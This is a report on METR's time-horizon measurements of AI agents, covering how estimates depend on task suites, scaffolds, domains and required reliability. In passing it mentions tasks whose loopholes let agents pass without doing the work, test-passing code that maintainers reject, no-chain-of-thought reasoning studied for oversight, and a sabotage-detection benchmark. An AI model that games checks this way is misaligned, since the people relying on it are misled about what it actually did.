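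METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks in its original suite, Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0), mostly took people eight hours or less, which was becoming too short. TH1.1, released in January 2026, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, for a total of 228. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, leaving out some that were no longer available and others that had never been near the frontier. The new estimates were generally within the old confidence intervals.

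*METR time horizons*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, estimated a faster trend for models since 2024, with the horizon doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, the horizon grows more than tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times if it doubles every seven months.

By spring 2026, TH1.1 had also become too easy to measure the leading models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, updated the estimates using METR's third suite, TH2. It estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached about a working week for leading models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones,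 some of which require judgement.

These figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. The horizon grew from nearly five hours to about forty in about a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. The comparison is rough because the suite changed during that time. Progress was faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

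Sources report different doubling times for what looks like the same chart. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's original plot, while Kwa and colleagues' main estimate was seven months. The seven-month figure covers the whole period since 2019, and figures of around four months cover only the more recent models. Anyone using a doubling time to plan ahead needs to know which period it covers.

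### What a horizon does not mean

An agent can fail tasks much shorter than its horizon and complete tasks much longer than it. The first agent in the table of slopes has a 17-hour horizon, but it fails 22% of four-hour tasks and 8% of one-hour tasks, and it completes about a third of 40-hour tasks. Besides confusing the horizon with the agent's own working time, people often mistake it for a limit below which the agent can be trusted.

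An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

This matters to anyone who plans to retry failed tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success on 97% of tasks. If instead the tasks divided as they did for GPT-5, and the agent had a 50% chance per attempt on the third with mixed results, five attempts would solve only about 66% of tasks, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

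## How much does the horizon depend on the task suite?

METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026 it measured the same model again on a changed set of tasks and got 3 hours 34 minutes. Even within software and research engineering, a horizon describes a model's results on one particular task suite. A different suite or a different way of timing people gives a different number.

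### The same models on two suites

METR turned TH1.0 into TH1.1 by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, 26 of which got a new human time. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let agents pass without doing the work. The table shows seven models that METR measured on both suites.

| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
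| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |

Under TH1.1, only the November 2023 version of GPT-4 falls outside its old 95% interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. This agreement offers limited reassurance because, as METR notes, the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while TH1.1 kept most of the old ones.

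The choice of tasks matters this much because an agent's result on a given task is seldom due to luck. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an AI either passed all of its runs at a task or failed all of them. If success depended only on chance and how long the task takes humans, the figure would have been about 60%. Swapping one task for another of the same length can therefore turn six failed runs into six successful ones.

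From TH1.0 to TH1.1, the older models' estimates fell and the newer models' rose, which makes progress look faster. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on TH1.0 and 89 times on TH1.1. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR had no rigid rule for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but for that calculation METR had to reuse its TH1.0 estimates for models from before 2023.

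METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. The move changed the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its rounds of action. To separate the effect of this move from that of the new task suite, METR ran three models on both suites with both systems. The results, in minutes, differ slightly from its main estimates.

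| Model | TH1.0 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.0 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 22 minutes under Vivaria and 41 under Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect shortened it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and lengthened it by three on the new ones. GPT-4o and o3 both had significantly higher average scores under Vivaria on the old tasks, so Vivaria's scaffold seems to have suited them better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the most from the switch to Inspect. Its horizon on the old tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, but with an interval of 71 to 437 minutes, much of that gain could be noise. The scaffold usually affects the horizon less than the tasks do, but it could still move a model across a nearby level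 boundary.

### Running out of long tasks

The task suite is nearly too easy to measure Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. Only failures on long tasks keep the estimate from rising, and Opus 4.6 had few of them. METR's bootstrap redraws the suite's 79 task families with replacement, so any one family is missing from more than a third of the redrawn datasets. When the missing families are ones that Opus 4.6 fails, the model appears to succeed at almost everything. The fitted curve then reaches 50% only far beyond the suite's longest task, which takes a person about 30 hours, so the 66-hour upper end is an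 extrapolation.

Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty in horizon estimates, but only for a while. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1.0 and 2.3 times the estimate on TH1.1. Opus 4.6 came out less than a month after METR released TH1.1, and the ratio was higher than for Opus 4.5.

Near the ceiling, details of the analysis also start to matter. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the values in a fitted curve from becoming extreme. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. One would expect this if the newer models' horizons lie where there is little data, because estimates there depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

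METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on May 8, 2026, the day it published a figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its page also listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models with no horizon estimate. METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to cover every release, so a level scheme that relied on its estimates could not have assigned a level to either model.

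The much longer tasks in TH2 raised the ceiling on the horizons that can be measured. But according to Faisal, most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, compared with 29% in TH1.1. A week-long horizon therefore rests largely on someone's judgement of how long the work would take. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in their title, which describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

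### Is a longer task a harder task?

A suite with perfect timings would still be flawed if human time were a poor guide to what is hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian checked this on METR's 228 tasks, using results from 26 AIs. Their statistical model estimates each task's difficulty and each AI's ability from the pattern of successes and failures, along with how difficulty rises with human time. Similarly, a school test question that most pupils get wrong counts as hard, however long the teacher expected it to take.

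Across the whole suite, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well, except between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises with time. Six of the AIs have horizons between two and 15 minutes, and for some of them the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

GPT-4's horizon fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, but both values lie within the flat stretch, so the drop represents only a small difference in ability. The flat stretch would also make a level boundary at, say, ten minutes nearly meaningless, because agents of almost the same ability could have horizons well above or well below it.

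Most people care more about boundaries at a day or a week, where the shape of the curve is less certain. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may not keep getting harder at the same rate. The curve could turn flat again somewhere beyond 30 hours. An agent might then go from one-day to one-week tasks with little improvement, and a "one-week" level would add little information to a "one-day" level. The curve could also turn steep, in which case the same fivefold step would take years.

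Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' abilities directly, without converting them into time. After a simple rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how much more able each new AI is on this suite. The conversion of that ability into minutes and hours is less certain, and autonomy levels defined in hours depend on it.

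### Whose hours?

METR times newcomers to each task. Contractors who were new to METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If that ratio applied to a 40-hour horizon, the same work would take a maintainer about two to eight hours, so the agent's horizon could fairly be described as a working week or a morning, depending on who was timed.

The ratio probably does not carry over in full to METR's suite. It comes from a small set of problems in one organisation's code, where knowing the project is a great advantage. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so there is less for an insider to know. Still, the choice of reference person depends on what the number is for. A company deciding between an agent and a freelancer should use the freelancer's time, but that figure would badly mislead a company deciding whether an agent can take over from its own senior engineer.

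A different reference group can distort the growth rate too. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software bugs that Anthropic used for its checkpoint. The benchmark's time estimates are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code. The horizon on these problems doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

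The likely reason is that the estimates are shorter than the times METR's contractors would take, mainly for the easiest problems. Suppose a bug with a listed time of five minutes really takes a contractor twenty, while a bug with a listed time of two hours takes about two hours. A weak model that can fix only the first kind gets a horizon that is four times too short. A strong model's horizon is about right, so the improvement between them looks four times larger than it was. If every listed time were four times too short, both horizons would be wrong but the improvement would be correct. This is why the consistent error that ErnestScribbler considered could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 and leave the doubling time almost unchanged.

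### Tidy tasks and automatic scores

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Their instructions are complete, nobody else changes the files while the agent is working, and a program can score the result. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes during the work. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. In the failed runs the researchers read, agents had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to find information nobody had pointed them to.

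However, agents improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks and showed no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is decent evidence that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. But the evidence covers only the range of messiness in METR's suite, where even the messiest tasks have automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the full range of software engineering work.

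Automatic scoring can also pass work that a human reviewer would reject. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent passes if its code change makes a set of tests succeed. A maintainer would also check that the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything the tests don't cover. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a follow-up study whose title reports that maintainers would not merge many of the changes that pass SWE-bench into their projects; the share was about half.

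Even a moderate rejection rate can shorten a horizon a great deal. Let *a* be the share of test-passing work that a maintainer accepts, and assume for simplicity that it is the same at every task length. The agent's chance of producing acceptable work is then *a* · *S*(*t*), where *S*(*t*) is its chance of passing the tests. For this to equal one half, *S*(*t*) must be 1/(2*a*). The agent in the earlier example has a 17-hour horizon and a slope of −0.6, which gives the following results:

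| Share of passing work accepted | Pass rate needed for 50% acceptance | Horizon for acceptable work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 17 hours |
| 80% | 62.5% | 9.5 hours |
| 67% | 75% | 4.8 hours |
| 50% | 100% | None |

The last row would require the agent to pass the tests every time, which it never quite does on this curve, however short the task. Real acceptance rates presumably vary with task length, so the table shouldn't be read as a correction to any published horizon. The table also counts a rejected change as worthless, but maintainers often send back people's first attempts too, and a change that needs ten minutes of tidying may still have saved a day. Even so, putting an agent in charge of a project when it passes the tests half the time is quite different from doing so when people accept its work half the time.

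METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. For one task in its November 2026 update, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Faisal, none was good enough to use, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models of the same generation as those tested have week-long horizons on other tasks.

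### What a level boundary needs

Forecasts of AI progress can tolerate a large error in the horizons if it affects all models alike. Many of these errors probably do, since Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. They argued in 2025 that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents doing many software tasks that take days or weeks. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which shifts the forecast by less than two years if horizons double every seven months, and by about one year if they double every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 shifts it by about four months at the faster rate.

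The trend is also disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 statistical analysis, fitted four reasonable models to the TH1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. One critic of METR's chart, replying to readers in the AI publication Transformer, rejected the argument that similar trends on other benchmarks confirm METR's, because those benchmarks also often rely on guessed human times, have similarly unrealistic tasks, and are all targets for which AI companies tune their models. This tuning is the most serious problem for the trend. A constant error would not change the slope, but if companies get better each year at training for benchmark-like tasks, the gap between test results and real work could grow along with the horizon.

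For past models on METR's kind of task, though, the growth rate has held up much better than any single horizon, but a level boundary depends on the single horizon. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any agent with a horizon of at least one working week, and a new agent measures exactly 40 hours. With an error of up to 2.3 times in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, or from about two working days to more than two working weeks. Because horizons double every few months, the company knows that its agents will pass the boundary soon if they haven't already. That may be enough to plan the safeguards, but not to decide whether this agent needs them.

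Meta's task tiers have the same problem. If a day means eight working hours and a week means forty, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts in the hour-to-a-day tier, covers the whole day-to-a-week tier and ends in the top tier. GPT-5's interval is much narrower, but if a boundary were set at three hours, GPT-5 would have moved up a level in January 2026 because METR revised its task suite.

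## Does one model have one horizon across kinds of work?

The same model's horizon can be far shorter or longer outside software and research engineering. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, where three orders of magnitude is roughly the difference between a working day and half a minute.

### From contest mathematics to mouse clicks

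METR first compared time horizons across domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). Its researchers chose nine existing benchmarks with published scores for many models and roughly estimated how long people would need to solve the problems.

The source of the human times varied by benchmark. METR had timed attempts for most of its own suite. For OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop computer tasks, the researchers took the lengths of human demonstrations and increased them to account for the 28% of tasks that people failed. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, allows three hours for 15 questions. The researchers divided that time among the questions by assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. For MATH, another collection of contest problems, one of the researchers, Thomas Kwa, built a simple app and attempted the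 problems.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about −0.6. Suppose every problem in a benchmark takes people ten minutes and a model solves 65% of them. With METR's assumed slope, the model's horizon is about 20 minutes. If the true slope were half as steep, the same score would give a horizon of about 40 minutes. METR warns that each benchmark's result is noisy, but the differences between domains were much larger than a factor of two.

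| Kind of work | Benchmarks | 50% time horizon, first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | METR's own suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, a mock AIME, GPQA | From 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable, because METR used a different method | About 20 months |
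| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | None that METR considered meaningful | None |

A model that could solve contest problems that take a strong student an hour or more was unreliable at desktop tasks that take an office worker a couple of minutes. *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, describes the same gap. People took a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%.

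Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of this. OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined to them. But agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it, so inaccurate clicks are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Video horizons are misleading for a different reason. The length of a video is a poor measure of human time, because a person with a video player can skip to the relevant scene. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this is a length of video rather than of human work. METR also suspects that an hour-long video rarely demands more steps of thought than a short one, because the questions stay about the same length.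 When it tested a small model on videos with the relevant passages marked, the length of those passages also made little or no difference.

METR checks whether length predicts difficulty before it calculates a horizon. It leaves out a benchmark if, for more than half the models, doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, price did not work as a substitute for length. The amount a client paid for a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, even though the work closely resembled tasks whose length does predict difficulty.

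### Office work and the one-day horizon of 2024

The largest apparent conflict with METR's figures comes from a survey of ordinary jobs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) estimated that by the third quarter of 2024, leading models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about a day. METR's horizon was about nine minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

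Researchers from an MIT group started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, wrote two realistic examples of each, and had more than 40 models answer them. People with experience in the job estimated how long each task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9 by what a manager would think of them. The threshold for success was 7, meaning "minimally sufficient" without editing.

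Parts of this design favour the models. The screening removed tasks where language models are of little use. A person judged whether each answer was good enough, whereas METR's agents usually had to produce work that passed automated checks. The durations were workers' estimates, and it is hard to know whether these are too long or too short on average.

The main reason for the gap, though, is the slope of the curve. In the March 2026 version of the study, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.31, or about 0.09 per doubling, compared with about 0.6 per doubling on METR's suite. When a curve is this flat, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. Five extra percentage points of success near 50% lengthen the horizon by about a quarter on METR's curve and more than fourfold on this one.

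The one-day figure depends heavily on the quality standard. With all the models pooled, the fitted success curve crosses 50% at about 55 hours of human time for minimally sufficient answers and at about two hours for answers of average quality. Yet on a four-hour task the two success rates are 59% and 48%, only 11 percentage points apart. For superior answers, the fitted rate is just 36% even on a one-minute task, so there is no 50% horizon.

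In this survey, doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by only about 10%, well short of the 28% that METR requires, so by METR's rule these data do not support a time horizon. The one-day estimate does not really contradict METR's estimate of under an hour, because the one-day figure gives very little information about length. The fitted curve may be flat partly because the task durations are rough estimates, and random errors in duration flatten such a curve.

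Mertens and colleagues call a steep curve a "crashing wave", in which models go quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of some length to nearly always succeeding. They call a flat curve a "rising tide", in which models improve gradually on short and long tasks alike. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the task length at which leading models succeeded half the time rose from three or four hours to a week. An autonomy scheme based on horizons would therefore have promoted these models from hours to a week, although their success rate on tasks of three or four hours rose from about 50% to about 65% over the same period.

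The July 2026 revision of the study covers more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 evaluations. Mertens and colleagues' headline finding is that success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to above 70% over the same period. When the curve of success against task length is flat, a success rate at a fixed length is a much more stable measure than a horizon.

The March version also compared 22 families of jobs. Average success ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, counting only the text-based parts of those jobs, such as writing a fault report but not making the repair. In about a quarter of the families, success clearly fell as tasks got longer, with slopes from −0.25 to −0.93 per tenfold increase in length. In the rest, the slope could not be distinguished from zero. Smaller samples make a slope harder to detect, so length may still matter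 in those jobs, but this evidence does not justify assigning them an autonomy level in hours.

### Work that depends on judgement

All of these benchmarks have an answer key or, for the job survey, a low bar for acceptance. METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues also included work for which success is harder to define, such as the evaluation designs that METR's staff found unusable. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026).

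There is no agreed list of correct philosophical conclusions to score a model against. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September using a collection of rated arguments, and the November task was probably based on the same material. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) built the collection, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, on the idea that people who disagree about a theory can often still agree on whether an objection to it is good. It contains 951 short critiques of philosophical and political positions. People with expertise rated each critique from 0 to 1 for qualities such as clarity, correctness and how strongly it counts against the position, then gave it an overall score.

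One example position tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters rated the strength of this objection 0, 0 and 0.1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. The human raters preferred a critique that found the hidden "ought" in the second premise, since saying that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true endorses her moral beliefs too.

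A model's score depends on how closely its ratings match the human ones. One method takes each pair of critiques of the same position and checks whether the model orders them as the human rater did, with a larger penalty for reversing a pair that the human considered far apart. This measures agreement with particular people, one of whom, Emery Cooper, rated almost the entire collection. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ratings are subjective, so a model could lose marks for a defensible opinion.

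Rating a short critique takes a person about 5 to 15 minutes. If METR's November task was similar, models with a horizon of a working week in software did worse than people on work that takes minutes. METR compared the quality of the models' judgements with people's and did not fit a curve by task length, so the result does not establish a five-minute horizon in philosophy. Still, a manager cannot assume that a model with a week-long software horizon has good judgement on small questions. There is no trend yet from which to predict when that will change, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work of this kind to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports.

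### The same model without written reasoning

A model's horizon also depends on how people run it. Most recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Turning this off makes them faster and cheaper. Safety researchers are interested in a model's horizon without a chain of thought because it indicates how much the model can work out without leaving a written record.

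In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), researchers told GPT-6 Astra to answer immediately, without planning or checking. They estimated that its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, for mathematics alone, was 30 minutes. With written reasoning and tools, the same model can finish tasks that take people about a working week.

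These estimates for work without written reasoning are uncertain. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the set was nearly too easy to measure it. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people between two and 96 hours, and assumed that the model would fail all of them. On the main set of short-answer benchmarks, this reduced the estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes. A model could reasonably be expected to fail a four-day problem if it had to answer at once, but the researchers chose how many imaginary benchmarks to add, and other choices gave central estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

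The gap between half an hour and a week also reflects different tasks, since METR did not use these 37 benchmarks. In a smaller experiment that kept the tasks the same, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. Extra text can evidently help even when it is irrelevant to the problem. On one set of strategy questions, however, shorter strings of numbers made the results worse.

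Even in this one mode, the horizon varied about 600-fold by subject. Among the 16 benchmarks with a usable estimate, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another agent's actions.

### One agent, three horizons

Suppose the charity from the earlier example now uses an agent for three kinds of work. The agent's horizon is 40 hours for programming, four hours for writing grant applications, and 20 minutes for operating the local council's website. Under Meta's task tiers, with a day of eight working hours and a week of forty, its autonomy level depends on how the manager combines the three figures.

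| Rule | Resulting horizon | Meta's tier |
|---|---|---|
| Best domain | 40 hours | A day to a week |
| Ordinary average | 14.8 hours | A day to a week |
| Longest horizon reached in most domains | 4 hours | An hour to a day |
| Geometric mean | 3.8 hours | An hour to a day |
| Worst domain | 20 minutes | A minute to an hour |

The manager has three jobs to hand over, each of which would take a person two hours. If the slope is −0.6 in every domain, the agent has a 93% chance of completing the programming job, 65% for the grant application and 17% for the council website job. Basing the agent's level on its best domain would encourage the manager to hand over the website job, which the agent will probably get wrong, while basing it on the worst would discourage the manager from handing over the programming job, which the agent will probably get right.

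Averages depend on how finely someone divides the work. If the manager splits programming into two domains, web development and data analysis, each with a 40-hour horizon, the geometric mean rises from 3.8 to 6.8 hours, although the agent is no better at anything. The manager could weight the domains by how much of each the charity needs, but the resulting level would be specific to this charity's work, and another company would need a different one.

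An agent's weakest domain matters most when one job requires all three kinds of work. A job might involve writing a program, drafting an application and submitting it through the website, with each part taking a human two hours. If the agent's chances of success in the three parts are independent, it would finish the whole job only about one time in ten. Raising its programming success rate from 93% to 100% would barely change that. METR similarly argues that the date when the whole economy is fully automated will probably depend on the skills that AI acquires last.

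### Can one level still work?

Giving each model a single level is defensible. Models that are good at one kind of intellectual work tend to be good at others, which suggests a general ability. Nguyen and Fithian reproduced METR's horizons almost exactly from one ability score per model, although all of their tasks came from METR's suite. Even in philosophy, Cooper and colleagues found that models' scores correlated well with their general capabilities. If one ability largely determines a model's performance in every domain, its software horizon could serve as its level, with a conversion table for other domains.

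METR's growth figures seemed to support this. In 2025, the horizon for computer use was about 50 times shorter than the one for software, but it was growing at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at one doubling every four months. One could then give a model a single level and add that its computer use lags its software work by nearly two years.

The conversion table works only if the ratios between domains stay roughly constant. The ratio for computer use seemed to at the time, but driving is a clear exception. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in 20 months, while one that doubles every 20 months grows twofold, so the ratio between them changes by a factor of 16. Ratios can also change quickly among the intellectual domains. In a year, a horizon grows 64-fold if it doubles every two months and fourfold if it doubles every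 six. Some of the difference in doubling times is probably measurement noise, but a table that needs correcting every few months is not much simpler than separate horizons.

There is also reason to expect the ratios to drift, because developers can train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, and this method suits code and mathematics far better than management or nursing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster recent progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's study could easily have missed such a difference, because nearly all of its evidence came from benchmarks, and people tend to build benchmarks where answers are easy to score.

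A measure of general ability can also rank models correctly without showing how much work any of them can do. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score highest. Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The index may still be right about which models are best, and a model can be useful without being as good as an employee. But the ranking alone was not enough to predict whether the top two would meet that standard.

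A single level is reasonable for comparing models or tracking the general pace of progress, as long as its name doesn't imply that a model can handle work of a given length in every field. A profile with a separate entry for each domain is much better for deciding what to delegate. The entries need not all be in hours. Programming can have a horizon because task length predicts difficulty there, but office work whose success rate barely changes with task length is better described by the success rate on typical tasks and the quality standard used to judge them.

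## How does the horizon change when more reliability is required?

Even in programming, where a horizon in hours makes the most sense, the horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. An agent that completes half of its week-long tasks may reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take half a day or less. People who delegate work usually want it to succeed more than half the time, so saying that an agent "completes week-long tasks" is of little use without a success rate.

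### Horizons at other success rates

METR's fitted curve, *S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon, gives a horizon for any success rate. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p*, set *S*(*t*) equal to *p*. Then 1 + (*t*/*h*)^β = 1/*p*. Subtracting 1 and taking the β-th root gives the horizon at success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% reliability the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% the bracket is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99. A gentle curve has a small β and therefore a large exponent, which makes these fractions much smaller.

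An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6 would have a 72% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Forty hours is about the working week that Kinniment and colleagues estimated for leading models. A β of 0.6 gives a gentler curve than the 0.87 in the earlier example, but it is realistic. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. For the eight-hour task, *t*/*h* is 0.2, and 0.2 to the power of 0.6 is 0.38, so the chance of success is 1/1.38, or 72%.

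| Success rate | Horizon, β = 0.6 | Horizon, β = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 18 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| 99% | 1 minute | 12 minutes |

Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% cuts the first agent's horizon to a tenth of its length. On Meta's scale, this moves the agent from the day-to-a-week tier to the hour-to-a-day tier.

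Requiring more reliability may only delay when agents reach a given autonomy level. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the 50% horizon in METR's 2025 data doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. If the two keep growing together at the recent pace, a tenfold gap would delay the level by only about a year.

### Why the last row is guesswork

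The one-minute figure comes from extending the formula far beyond what METR's data can support. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, but the whole TH1.1 suite has only 228. Even with 300 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail about three and an agent with a rate of 98% would fail about six, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Yet on the curve with β = 0.6, the 98% horizon is more than three times as long as the 99% horizon.

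Faulty tasks can also distort horizons at high reliability levels. If scoring errors made 2% of the tasks in a suite impossible, no agent could pass more than 98% of the suite, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

The formula also has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect the estimates for short ones and vice versa. METR demonstrated this by editing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the edited agent is strictly better than the real one, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The edit removed a few failures on very easy tasks that had been flattening the whole curve.

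Even 80% horizons are much less certain than they look. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* distinguishes the horizon for a task of average difficulty for its length from the horizon for a task picked at random. The two are the same at 50% reliability but differ about tenfold at 80%, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was 110 minutes for the average task and about five minutes for the random one, compared with METR's estimate of 42 minutes.

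METR's researchers replied that their method comes closer to the random-task version, which both sides consider the right one for practical purposes. One of the researchers had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the critic's analysis included tasks whose human times were only estimates, which adds noise. Using 80% as the standard for a level would therefore give a more useful number, but with a wider margin of error.

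### Does an agent become less likely to fail as it goes on?

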